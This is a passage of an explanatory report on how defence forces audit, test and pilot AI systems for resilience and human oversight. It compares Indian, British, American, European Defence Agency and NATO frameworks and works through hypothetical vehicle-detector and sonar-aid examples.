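# Evaluating trustworthy AI for defence: audits, acceptance tests and pilots for resilience and human oversight

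## What has to be shown before a defence force adopts an AI system

An AI system is trustworthy if there is evidence that it does what its users need, within stated limits, and that people can supervise and correct it. Defence ministries have published principles for such systems, which repeatedly require that they keep working under attack and in changed conditions, and that people can oversee them. A procurement officer cannot decide whether to sign a contract from principles alone. Someone must first turn the principles into requirements and gather evidence on whether the system meets them. The defence force can then adopt the system, adopt it with limits on its use, or refuse it.

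Before adopting an AI system, a defence force needs sufficient confidence in it, not proof that it is perfect. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisation MITRE, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks. How much confidence is sufficient depends on the use. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) ties it to how much users rely on the system, and allows the argument that an AI system is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. The directive also forbids adoption if a system is so hard to assure that too much risk remains.

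The US president has also put pressure on the armed forces and security agencies by directing them to adopt AI faster, as reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). Requiring evidence need not slow adoption. Kapusta and colleagues blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about testing and requirements, and argue that clear rules for evidence would get systems to users sooner.

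A hypothetical army brigade flies small surveillance drones, and its analysts review the video by eye. A supplier offers software that marks images that contain a military vehicle, so that the analysts can look at those first. The brigade wants to know whether it can rely on the marks.

### How a model gets its behaviour from data

The supplier's engineers collected thousands of drone images, had people label the ones with vehicles in them, and used these to train a machine-learning model, which is in essence a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on some images, measures how far the output is from the human labels, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The engineers never wrote down what a truck looks like, and whatever separates a truck from a barn roof ends up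 spread across the parameters.

The code that trains the vehicle detector is generic. Engineers could use much the same code to train a tumour detector on X-rays, so a reviewer learns little from it about which vehicles the model will miss. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers of AI-enabled systems, distinguishes decision logic that programmers write by hand from logic that comes from patterns in training data. It also warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. Testers therefore need the exact version of the model that the brigade would use, even if reviewers have approved its code and training data.

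In ordinary software engineering, engineers divide each requirement on a system into requirements on its software, then into detailed instructions that a programmer implements and a tester checks. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that with machine learning, this process often can't be carried through to the detailed level. For example, no engineer can point to the part of a vehicle detector that implements "find trucks under trees".

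Testing every input is impossible too. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Large conventional programs also have too many possible inputs to test, but engineers can reason from the written rules about cases that nobody has run. As Kapusta and colleagues point out, modern neural networks typically have no formal theory that guarantees their behaviour, and a small change in the input may change the output completely.

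The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain a single output in terms a person can follow, but holds that tests can still establish how well a system performs overall and how much risk it carries. This position is reasonable if the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. A high score on summer farmland, for example, is weak evidence of how well the system will perform in snow.

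### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose testers run the detector on 1,000 images that the supplier has never seen, 100 of which show a vehicle.

| | Vehicle in the image | No vehicle in the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector marks the image | 90 (hits) | 60 (false alarms) | 150 |
| Detector leaves it unmarked | 10 (misses) | 840 (correct) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its marks that are right, here 90 of 150, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty images that it marks, here 60 of 900, or about 6.7%. Accuracy is the share of all images that it gets right, here 93%. Accuracy sounds the best of the four but is the least useful, because a detector that never marked anything would be right on 90% of these images while finding no vehicles.

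Engineers can usually reduce missed detections by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Lowering the score at which the detector marks an image raises recall but also produces more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much a miss would harm the brigade and how many false alarms its analysts can handle, neither of which the supplier can know.

Precision also depends on how common vehicles are, and they tend to be far more common in test sets than in the field. A real patrol might produce 10,000 images, of which only 10 contain a vehicle. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the detector finds 9 of the 10 and raises 666 false alarms among the other 9,990. Precision drops from 60% to 1.3%, so only one in every 75 marks is a real vehicle.

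### The properties to prove, and the ways to prove them

A system's *operating envelope* is the set of tasks and conditions it has been specified and tested for. For the detector, it might be detecting trucks and armoured vehicles on farmland, in daylight, from a height of 300 to 1,000 metres. British documents call roughly the same thing the operational design domain.

*Robustness* is how little performance falls when inputs or conditions differ from those of training. A detector is fairly robust to haze if its recall drops from 90% in clear air to 86% in haze, but not if it drops to 40%. *Resilience* is the broader ability to withstand attack, damage or change, to fail in a tolerable way and to recover. A detector that is robust to every kind of weather may still have no resilience to a lost video link. When jamming cuts the link, a resilient system shows the analyst a plain warning instead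 of a frozen picture, and works again soon after the link returns.

*Human oversight* is people's practical ability to understand, question, override and stop a system in time. An analyst has it if they can open the image behind a mark, reject the mark and go back to watching by eye before a report leaves the headquarters. An analyst who sees only a list of coordinates, with ten seconds for each, has very little oversight even with a stop button.

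A buyer can check whether a system has these properties by examining existing evidence or by running new tests. In an *audit*, someone independent of the developer examines evidence, records and data against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether images from the supplier's test set were also in its training set, which would make the reported recall unreliable. In a *developmental test*, engineers look for faults and check specifications while they are still building the system. The supplier might find that the detector misses vehicles under camouflage nets, for example, and collect more images of them. In an *operational test*, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. For the detector, these users could be analysts on a night shift during an exercise, working with the brigade's own computers and a poor radio link.

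An *acceptance test* has a pass mark that the buyer sets in advance and uses to decide whether to accept the system. The brigade might demand a recall of at least 85% and no more than 20 false alarms per flight hour, and refuse the software if it misses either mark. An operational test can serve as an acceptance test only if the buyer sets the pass mark before seeing the results.

### Why defence is a hard case

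Defence has to deal with all of these difficulties together, while other fields share only some of them. Banks, for example, face fraudsters who adapt, and surgeons can make irreversible errors.

The most obvious difficulty is the enemy. Statistical testing assumes that future inputs will resemble the sample, but an enemy deliberately makes them differ. Against the brigade's detector, an enemy can hang nets, set out decoys or paint a truck with a pattern chosen to fool the model, and can try something else when a trick stops working. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires confidence that weapons with autonomous functions will work against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures.

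Existing review bodies can miss attacks such as deceptive images. Kapusta and colleagues describe a team of security testers who look for familiar software holes and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both pass the system without testing it against a deceptive image. Civil products bring a related problem, because their designers may have assumed that nobody would try to break them. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the difference between civil and military conditions the "military delta" and requires the buyer to identify it and test how far performance drops.

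Data is also scarce, because the events that matter most in war are rare and armies cannot stage real battles to collect it. Engineers fill the gap with simulation. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes a working group's use case on collision avoidance for drones, in which the model is both trained and verified using simulated scenarios. The group acknowledges that it can be hard to make these scenarios accurate and representative. If the same simulator is used for both training and verification, a flaw in it can distort the model and also prevent testers from detecting the problem.

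Secrecy limits who can check a military AI system. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's rules, a model built from classified data takes at least the same classification as the data, so many of the outside experts who might find its faults will never see it. Sharing the work among allies would not easily solve this, because partner countries differ in their legal requirements and assurance standards, as the Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* notes.

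Finally, some harm is permanent, such as deaths from a mistaken strike, and a later software update cannot undo it. Switching the system off is not always safe either. The brigade can turn off its detector and go back to watching video, but a ship whose missile defence shuts down at the first fault is open to attack. This is why British policy asks designers to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational".

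The people who take over from a failed system may be out of practice. In another of the European Defence Agency's cases, operators lose part of a sensor network they have come to rely on. Their workload rises just as their picture of the situation gets worse, and the working group wants them to train for different combinations of failure. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, adds that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure strain human judgment more when time is short. A test in a quiet room is therefore poor evidence of how well people will oversee the system in a headquarters under fire.

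### Decision aids, supervised systems and autonomous systems

What a buyer has to prove depends on how much a person does between the model's output and its effect. A decision aid, such as the brigade's detector, gives information or advice, and a person decides and acts. If the software also steered the drone to follow any vehicle it marked, while an analyst watched and could recall the drone, it would be a supervised system. If the drone patrolled out of radio contact and selected what to follow without human input, it would be an autonomous system.

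For weapons the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), in its annex of definitions, has a finer scale of five levels:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target, and a person must approve before the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks, under a supervisor who can abort.
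- L5: a program does both from the goals set at the start, with no further human involvement.

The United States draws the line for "autonomous" at a different point on the scale. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so it covers L4. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while an update of the directive was pending, people routinely conflate these classes, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. A contract that says only "autonomous" or "human in the loop" allows the same confusion.

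A person using a decision aid can prevent harm only if they can spot its errors, so their presence alone does not justify requiring less evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that mistakes in systems that produce information can be subtler than those of a machine that moves, and that a credible but wrong output may mislead an operator into a poor decision. Some of the evidence for a decision aid must therefore show how well its users catch errors, not just how well the model performs.

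### Verifiable resilience and the order of the work

Verifiable resilience is resilience shown by evidence that someone other than the developer can check. It is not the name of an official standard, and no single definition of it is in force. Several frameworks make the demand in words of their own:

- For the UK Ministry of Defence, resilience is the quality of managing and recovering from failure.
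- The European Defence Agency defines it as quick recovery after an incident and proposes to measure it by the mean time to recovery.
- The U.S. Department of Defense's testing manual puts withstanding errors and recovering quickly under the word "reliable".
- The U.S. Department of Defense's weapons directive wants AI that is resilient in real-world settings and against attack and spoofing.
- SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), from an American research centre, pairs operational resilience with the ability to survive cyberattack.

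A system can do well on the European measure and still fail the American directive's demand. For example, a detector that crashes every ten hours but restarts within thirty seconds has an excellent recovery time, yet an enemy may be able to fool it all day with painted decoys without causing a crash. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes inconsistent evaluation to the lack of universally accepted definitions. In HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026), a report from a software-engineering workshop, participants were still asking how resilience could become a concrete metric. Until researchers agree, each buyer has to specify which attacks, failures and recovery times it means.

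The work therefore starts with the requirement. The audit comes next, because a test on contaminated data or on the wrong version of the model wastes time. Tests then move from the laboratory to realistic exercises, with pass marks fixed beforehand. A system that passes goes into a pilot, a limited period of real use in which commanders can still withdraw it easily. Monitoring lasts as long as the system is in service, since the enemy, the terrain and the sensors will all change. Kapusta and colleagues describe three phases in much the same order, which are preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. The evidence from each step goes into an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it.

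A change to the system can also mean repeating earlier tests. If the supplier retrains the detector on winter images, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires tests of the detector's old behaviour as well as the new, because learning to find trucks in snow may have made it worse at finding them on grass.

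## What the Indian, British, American and European frameworks require

An officer writing requirements for the brigade's vehicle detector would normally start from their own country's rules. India, Britain, the United States, the European Defence Agency and NATO have all issued documents on trustworthy or responsible military AI. Most of these documents call for systems to be reliable and for people to remain responsible for them. They differ much more in whom they bind, what evidence they require and who can reject a system.

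### India's Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework

India has a framework specifically for evaluating military AI, the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework and Guidelines. General Anil Chauhan, as Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir V. Kamat, chairman of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched it on 17 October 2024. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, lists the framework's five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

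The framework sets criteria for evaluators under each of its principles, and the separate guidelines give developers measures for meeting them. For the vehicle detector, a criterion might be that recall holds steady in haze, and a matching measure might be to add hazy images to the training data. These examples are invented because the government's public summary doesn't include the real criteria or measures. Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, called the framework "risk-based", which usually means riskier systems face harder checks, but the summary doesn't give risk levels either.

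DRDO does not appear to have published the full text of the framework, and there is no public record of evaluators accepting, limiting or refusing a system under it. The armed forces may well use it on classified projects, but outsiders cannot check this.

Even the framework's status is unclear. The Government of India's *UNSG Submission* on military AI, filed with the United Nations the year after the launch, describes India as still "developing" the framework. In October 2026, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told a UN committee that India "has developed" it, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). DRDO may have revised the framework after the launch, or the submission may have been loosely worded. A supplier who wanted to comply would need to ask the ministry which version applies.

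The framework also seems to lack legal force. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, argues that India's governance of defence AI has no explicit, enforceable mechanisms and relies on each organisation's internal practices. The Defence Acquisition Procedure already has a chapter on projects whose main product is the output of an AI system, and the ministry could enforce the framework by making an ETAI evaluation a condition of those contracts. Gowri describes the chapter and the framework but mentions no rule that connects them.

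It is also unclear who would approve individual systems. A Defence AI Council gives strategic guidance and a Defence AI Project Agency supports implementation, but Gowri does not describe either as having that role. DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group developed the framework, and Varughese said that DRDO would play a key role in implementing it, but DRDO also builds military AI. The defence ministry told a parliamentary committee that DRDO's active research includes lethal autonomous weapons, according to ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026). One part of DRDO could still evaluate another part's work fairly, but only if the evaluators did not answer to the people whose project they were judging.

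The ministry also told the same committee that AI techniques are "not amenable to verified decision-making" and are therefore likely to produce unintended outcomes. A charitable reading is that nobody can verify each decision in advance, which is compatible with testing how often a system is right. Taken literally, the statement would leave little point in an evaluation framework. The ministry preferred semi-automatic control, in which AI supports a recommendation.

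The five principles do not include human oversight. India does consider it essential, and its UN submission gives human judgement and oversight their own paragraph and links them to compliance with the laws of war. Without the criteria, however, outsiders cannot tell whether an ETAI evaluator has to test oversight or can pass a system on its technical performance alone. Gowri recommends that in India people first take part in the system's decisions, later supervise them, and eventually step back as confidence grows. This recommendation does not describe what the framework now requires.

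### Whom the British directive binds

Britain published its rules in November 2024 in the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The directive applies to everyone in the ministry who works with AI, including researchers, buyers, trials units and end users. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones.

The UK Ministry of Defence lists object-detection software for surveillance as an example of what the directive covers, so the brigade's detector would fall under it. Decision aids for planning and language models for personnel work would too. Search engines, predictive text on phones and ordinary office tools used for low-risk work are outside its scope.

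The directive applies to suppliers through their contracts. Ministry teams must require a supplier to show that it is competent to deliver a product to the level of confidence the product's use demands. If the supplier builds on other companies' software, as nearly all do, it must also argue convincingly that this does not undermine confidence in the product.

Even requirements worded as "must" allow some flexibility. The covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. If a system cannot meet all the requirements, teams may tailor them, provided that they assess and manage the added risk. Two projects under the same directive can therefore produce quite different evidence.

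The rules rest on five principles from a 2022 policy:

- *Human-centricity:* teams assess the good and bad effects of a system on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action.
- *Responsibility:* named people answer for the system's outcomes and have defined means of control.
- *Understanding:* the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
- *Bias and harm mitigation:* those responsible look for unintended bias and harm and reduce them.
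- *Reliability:* the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

### What a British project has to show

A project must define performance targets for the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the system meets them with a level of confidence that fits the risk of failure. The directive contains no figures and no general scale of dependability. A team replacing an existing method must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent".

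An overall comparison like this can hide conditions in which the detector does worse than analysts. Suppose analysts working alone find 80% of vehicles on open roads and 60% under trees, while the detector finds 95% on roads and 40% under trees. If most vehicles in the test are on roads, the detector scores higher overall. An enemy who learned of the weakness would drive under the trees. The brigade would need a separate target for woodland, which the directive permits but does not explicitly require.

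The 2022 policy did not mention resilience under reliability. The directive adds it as a related need, together with ease of maintenance, but no compulsory clause sets a time for recovery. Other clauses cover much of what resilience involves. Teams must analyse how the system could reasonably fail and design against those failures where possible. Their security analysis must consider poisoned training data and inputs made to mislead the model. They must also demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the operating envelope.

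For the detector, that last duty means testing what happens if a drone flies over snow when the supplier has specified only summer farmland. The detector does not have to find trucks in snow, but it must behave safely, perhaps by warning the analyst that its marks are unreliable.

The directive requires some independence in testing. Projects must keep separate datasets for training the model, for the developers' own tests, and for a separate team to verify performance. They should collect the verification data separately from the training data where possible. This protects against developers assessing their own work, but the verifiers may still belong to the same ministry or company. For large projects and those with significant ethical risk, the directive also recommends an ethics manager and an independent means of ethics assurance, but a project can go ahead without them.

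The ministry's policy on oversight is "meaningful human control", exercised through whatever human involvement suits the context. For each agreed use, every project must explain where people are involved and who is accountable. It must also analyse which tasks fall to people and which to the machine, and show that this division leaves no gap in accountability. Users must take part in design and testing, including tests after retraining.

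Under these duties, the project would have to write down what the analyst controls, which would reveal if an analyst sees only a list of coordinates and has ten seconds for each. The directive calls for acceptance criteria on human factors but leaves their content to the project, which would still have to decide whether thirty seconds is enough and how many false marks an analyst has to catch.

### Who approves a British system

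Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project:

- Critical and severe risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.
- Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
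- Moderate and minor risks stay within the Army, the Navy or another of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, which can delegate the decision further down.

Teams rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards are in place and work as intended. This rating can be too low for systems that depend on human oversight. A missed vehicle could lead a patrol into an ambush, so the detector's risk without safeguards is high. The project team might argue that analysts will still look through the unmarked images, and rate the residual risk as moderate. The Army itself could then approve the detector. If busy analysts stop looking at those images, the rating was too low and the wrong people made the decision. Teams need evidence of how analysts behave before anyone relies on the rating, but the directive asks for the first rating at the outset of a project, when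 there is little such evidence. Teams must repeat the assessment if a material change alters the risk.

Each of the main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have suitable assurance. When a system moves from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. The organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, which must be based on evidence an auditor could check. If a fielded system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

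The ministry planned a second part of the directive with practical guidance. When Part 1 came out, the ministry had preliminary versions of this guidance available internally, including sets of assurance questions and a template for describing a model's properties. It later issued an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* for people working on projects. Such guidance can help the brigade's officer organise the work, but Part 1 sets the duties and approval levels.

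### The American principles and the new meaning of "responsible AI"

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two matter most for resilience and oversight. The reliability principle requires each system to have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department to test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The governability principle requires engineers to design systems so that it is possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended.

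The principles cover both combat and non-combat systems, but they are a page of general commitments that specify no test, threshold or approving official. In November 2023, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office tried to close part of this gap with a Responsible AI Toolkit, an online collection of questions and tools for project teams to use from their first plans through to monitoring in service. Its use is voluntary, and teams largely assess themselves. Firmer duties come chiefly from the department's rules on operational testing and its directive on autonomous weapons.

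In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave "responsible AI" a different meaning. The strategy rejects models with ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers. It also calls for models free of supplier usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth ordered officials to make benchmarks of objectivity a primary criterion for buying models and to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts.

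A tester of the vehicle detector can use almost none of this definition. The software marks images and doesn't answer questions, so ideological tuning is barely relevant, and the definition omits resilience and human oversight. The contract language matters because it would stop the supplier from forbidding the use of the detector's marks in targeting. But a supplier may restrict a use because it has never tested the system for it. If the supplier prohibits night flights for that reason, a clause allowing every lawful use removes the prohibition, but the detector remains untested at night.

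The strategy also treats some testing and certification rules as obstacles to rapid fielding, and provides for officials to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Supporters can argue that slow approval can also lead to deaths if soldiers go without a useful tool. That is a reason to waive tests that would not change the fielding decision, but a weak reason to waive tests that would show whether the tool works. The strategy's definition of responsible AI does not help officials distinguish between these two kinds of test.

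### The European Defence Agency, NATO and the EU AI Act

The European Defence Agency helps the defence ministries of EU member states cooperate but cannot order them to test anything, so its May 2025 white paper is advisory. A ministry could copy the paper's measure of recovery time and its scale of human involvement in weapons into a contract. It would still have to set the longest recovery time and the highest level of autonomy it will accept, and decide who checks the supplier's figures.

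NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The wording on reliability and governability closely follows the American text of 2020. NATO adds robustness to the properties that members should test, and mentions NATO or national certification procedures as a way to test them. The principles are a political commitment, and the allies are responsible for implementing them.

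A common certificate could make this agreement usable for buyers. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence said the standard was still in development and that how to make allies' ethical and technical rules work together was "a live discussion".

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight for high-risk civil systems, but it does not apply to AI that is placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU says it excluded these uses because national security remains the responsibility of member states and international law is a better framework for military AI.

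The word "exclusively" matters to suppliers that also have civil customers. If the company behind the vehicle detector sells it only to armies, the Act does not apply. If it also offers the same product to police forces or border guards, the civil version falls under the Act and may have to meet its requirements for high-risk systems. The brigade could then ask for the documents the company prepared for its civil customers, which would be useful evidence of ordinary performance but might contain little about decoys or jamming.

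### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Binding or advisory | Resilience demanded | Oversight demanded | Pass marks | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: ETAI framework, 2024 | No enforceable mechanism, according to Gowri | Robustness and security are principles; criteria not public | Not among the five principles; India affirms it separately | None public | Unclear; DRDO has a key role |
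| UK: JSP 936 Part 1, 2024 | Binding on ministry staff, with room for tailoring | Analysis of failures and attacks; safe behaviour outside the operating envelope; no recovery time | Projects must show where people exercise control and who is accountable | Each project sets its own | Separate verification team; approval by risk level; yearly statements |
| US: principles of 2020 and toolkit of 2023 | Principles are department policy; toolkit is voluntary | Safety and security tests within defined uses | People stay responsible and can deactivate the system | Left open | Mostly self-assessment under the toolkit |
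| US: strategy of January 2026 | Instructions to department officials | Not in its definition of responsible AI | Not in its definition of responsible AI | Calls for objectivity benchmarks | None set by the definition |
| European Defence Agency: white paper, 2025 | Advisory | Suggests measuring recovery time | Scale of human involvement in weapons | Left open | Left to each ministry |
| NATO: principles, 2021 | Political commitment | Robustness tests within defined uses | Suitable human-machine interaction and means to deactivate | Left open | Through NATO or national procedures |

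### Whether the frameworks agree

The British ministry describes its principles as "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's, which is fair at the level of principles. Both call for reliable systems, less unintended bias and people who are accountable for the results. The American principles of 2020 do too, and India's five overlap with them on reliability and fairness. Most of the headings in one country's document would be familiar to readers of another's.

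The frameworks agree less on what the officer must test. The American principle of reliability calls for testing within a system's defined uses, while the British directive requires tests inside the operating envelope, at its edges and for inputs beyond it. A supplier that defined the detector's use as summer farmland could meet the American principle without testing it on images of snow, but would still have to show the British ministry that it behaves safely in snow. Other American rules may well require testing in snow.

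Requirements for human oversight differ in a similar way. A detector with a working off switch largely meets the American and NATO requirement that people can deactivate it. A British project must also describe the analyst's role and involve analysts in the tests. Neither the switch nor the description proves that a tired analyst will notice a wrong mark in time.

The meaning of "responsible AI" has diverged the most. A British Responsible AI Senior Officer oversees accountability, assurance and ethical risk, while an American official applying the January 2026 definition checks for ideological tuning and for suppliers' limits on lawful use. Britain and the United States could therefore both certify a model as responsible without checking any of the same things.

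In practice, the British ministry requires its own check of AI developed abroad, even if an ally has approved it. The Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that the AI meets British policy, and the AI must have a statement of ethics assurance. Some repetition is sensible because allies use the same software on different missions. But if the frameworks really required the same evidence, the ministry could do much of its check by reading the ally's assessment.

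None of the public documents sets a minimum recall, a maximum recovery time or a share of errors that operators must catch. This is reasonable, since the British directive covers both personnel software and weapons, and no single figure could suit both. But without set figures, projects can choose easy targets, and the people choosing them are often those who want the system. British approval levels only partly solve this, because they depend on the ethical risk rating, and a modest rating leaves the decision to people close to the project.

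The brigade therefore cannot take its pass marks from any of these frameworks and has to derive them from its own mission. It should be able to explain to someone outside the project why it requires a recall of 85% rather than 80%.

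## Writing requirements that can be tested

None of the frameworks includes pass marks, so the buyer has to set them. A principle such as "reliable" becomes testable when the buyer specifies a measure, the test conditions, a threshold, a confidence level and a named owner. The owner decides whether the evidence meets the requirement, approves any change to its wording and is accountable for both decisions.

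The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, acknowledges that the American principles have no well-established metrics. It also says the duty to let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force must become a "testable hypothesis", a statement that a test could show to be false. "Operators stay in control" does not meet this standard, because almost any test result would be compatible with it.

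Suppose a navy wants a sonar aid for its minehunting ships. The ship's sonar sends pulses of sound ahead and turns the echoes into a picture, in which an operator looks for sea mines among rocks, wrecks and lost anchors. The aid is software that marks possible mines in that picture. The navy and the aid are hypothetical, like the brigade and its vehicle detector, and so are all the figures for them. The navy has four demands:

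- The aid has a recall of at least 0.90.
- It raises at most two false alarms an hour.
- It leaves the operator 60 seconds to decide about each mark.
- It works across five environmental factors with three levels each.

All four contain numbers, but none is ready for a test.

### The mission and the harm from each error

The requirement should start from the navy's task, which is to find the mines in a channel before other ships use it. The Department of Defense advises against requiring AI, because using AI is a design choice. A supplier with a better conventional program should be able to bid.

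The navy's next step is to list the ways in which the aid can be wrong:

| Error | Harm | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It misses a mine | A ship may hit the mine | The operator, if they still watch the whole picture |
| It marks a rock | The ship stops to inspect it, and the channel stays closed for longer | The operator, or the camera on an inspection robot |
| It marks a mine too late | The ship may be unable to stop in time | Probably nobody |
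| It fails without a warning | The operator takes an unmarked picture for a safe channel | The operator, if they notice the silence |

This list shows whether the navy's numbers make sense. If a channel holds ten mines and the aid's misses are independent, a recall of 0.90 gives it only a 35% chance of finding all ten (0.9¹⁰). The aid alone therefore can't establish that a channel is safe. The navy accepts 0.90 because the operator keeps watching the raw picture and a second ship surveys the channel afterwards. If the navy dropped the second survey to save time, it would need a higher recall.

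The limit on false alarms comes from the ship's timetable. Suppose operators reject half of the false alarms on sight, and a robot needs 20 minutes to inspect each of the others. Two false alarms an hour would then take up 20 minutes of the ship's time every hour, and four would take up 40.

### Risk as a guide to test effort

Testing everything equally hard would waste ship time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation, wants the effort to match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) applies this principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need approval if people rely on those outputs in a safety-related activity without checking them.

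By the same reasoning, the sonar aid's misses and false alarms need different amounts of testing. Operators and robots check the spots it marks, but nobody inspects the unmarked seabed as carefully. The navy should therefore put most of its test effort into misses, even though false alarms will annoy its crews more.

How much the system does without a person also matters. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, 2024) puts systems that inform or advise people at Level 1, and systems that also decide and act under human oversight at Level 2. It classifies a system by its highest capability. If the supplier added a function that stops the ship automatically, the aid would move from Level 1 to Level 2, even if captains rarely switched the function on.

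Older safety standards define risk levels, but most machine-learning models cannot meet their targets. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares the failure rates. At the strictest level in standards for industrial machinery, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times when it is needed. Machine-learning models for common classification tasks are wrong between once in ten and once in a thousand times. The comparison is loose, because engineers apply the strict figure to random hardware faults and not to software. Still, an aid with a recall of 0.90 fails a thousand times as often as even the lenient end of that range allows. A contract that demanded the strictest level from the model would attract either no bids or dishonest ones. The navy has to make up the shortfall in safety with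 other measures, such as the second survey.

### The operating envelope, or operational design domain

Regulators of driverless vehicles use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions a driving system is meant to work in. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites a 2020 British specification that gives manufacturers a taxonomy for describing these conditions. The domain can have legal effects. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, heavy driverless trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach their domain. The *Stay in Your Lane Act*, a US Senate bill summarised by congress.wiki, would require manufacturers to publish each system's domain and ensure that the system never operates outside it. AAMVA, an association of North American motor-vehicle authorities,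 has asked for crash reports to record whether the driving system was inside its domain at the time.

A domain is useful to a tester only if it is defined precisely. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* finds that existing definitions for road vehicles are often too ambiguous to check against a dataset. "Moderate clutter" on the seabed would be too ambiguous as well, because two testers could classify the same recording differently.

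EASA's concept paper for aviation divides the idea into two layers. The *operational domain* describes the conditions for the whole system, and the *operational design domain* refines them for the machine-learning part. The second layer adds properties of the sensor, such as blur from a vibrating camera, and its ranges can be narrower. Suppose the minehunter can work in waves of up to 3 metres, but the aid's model only in waves of up to 2.5 metres. Between those heights, the crew can still hunt mines, but they must do it without the aid and need to know that.

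EASA's guidance does not tell developers how to write a domain down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which includes work from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table for the purpose. A simple one for the sonar aid might be:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the seabed | Mud | Sand | Rock |
| Water depth | 10–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m |
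| Mine-sized objects per square kilometre | Under 10 | 10–50 | 51–200 |
| Wave height | Under 0.5 m | 0.5–1.25 m | 1.25–2.5 m |
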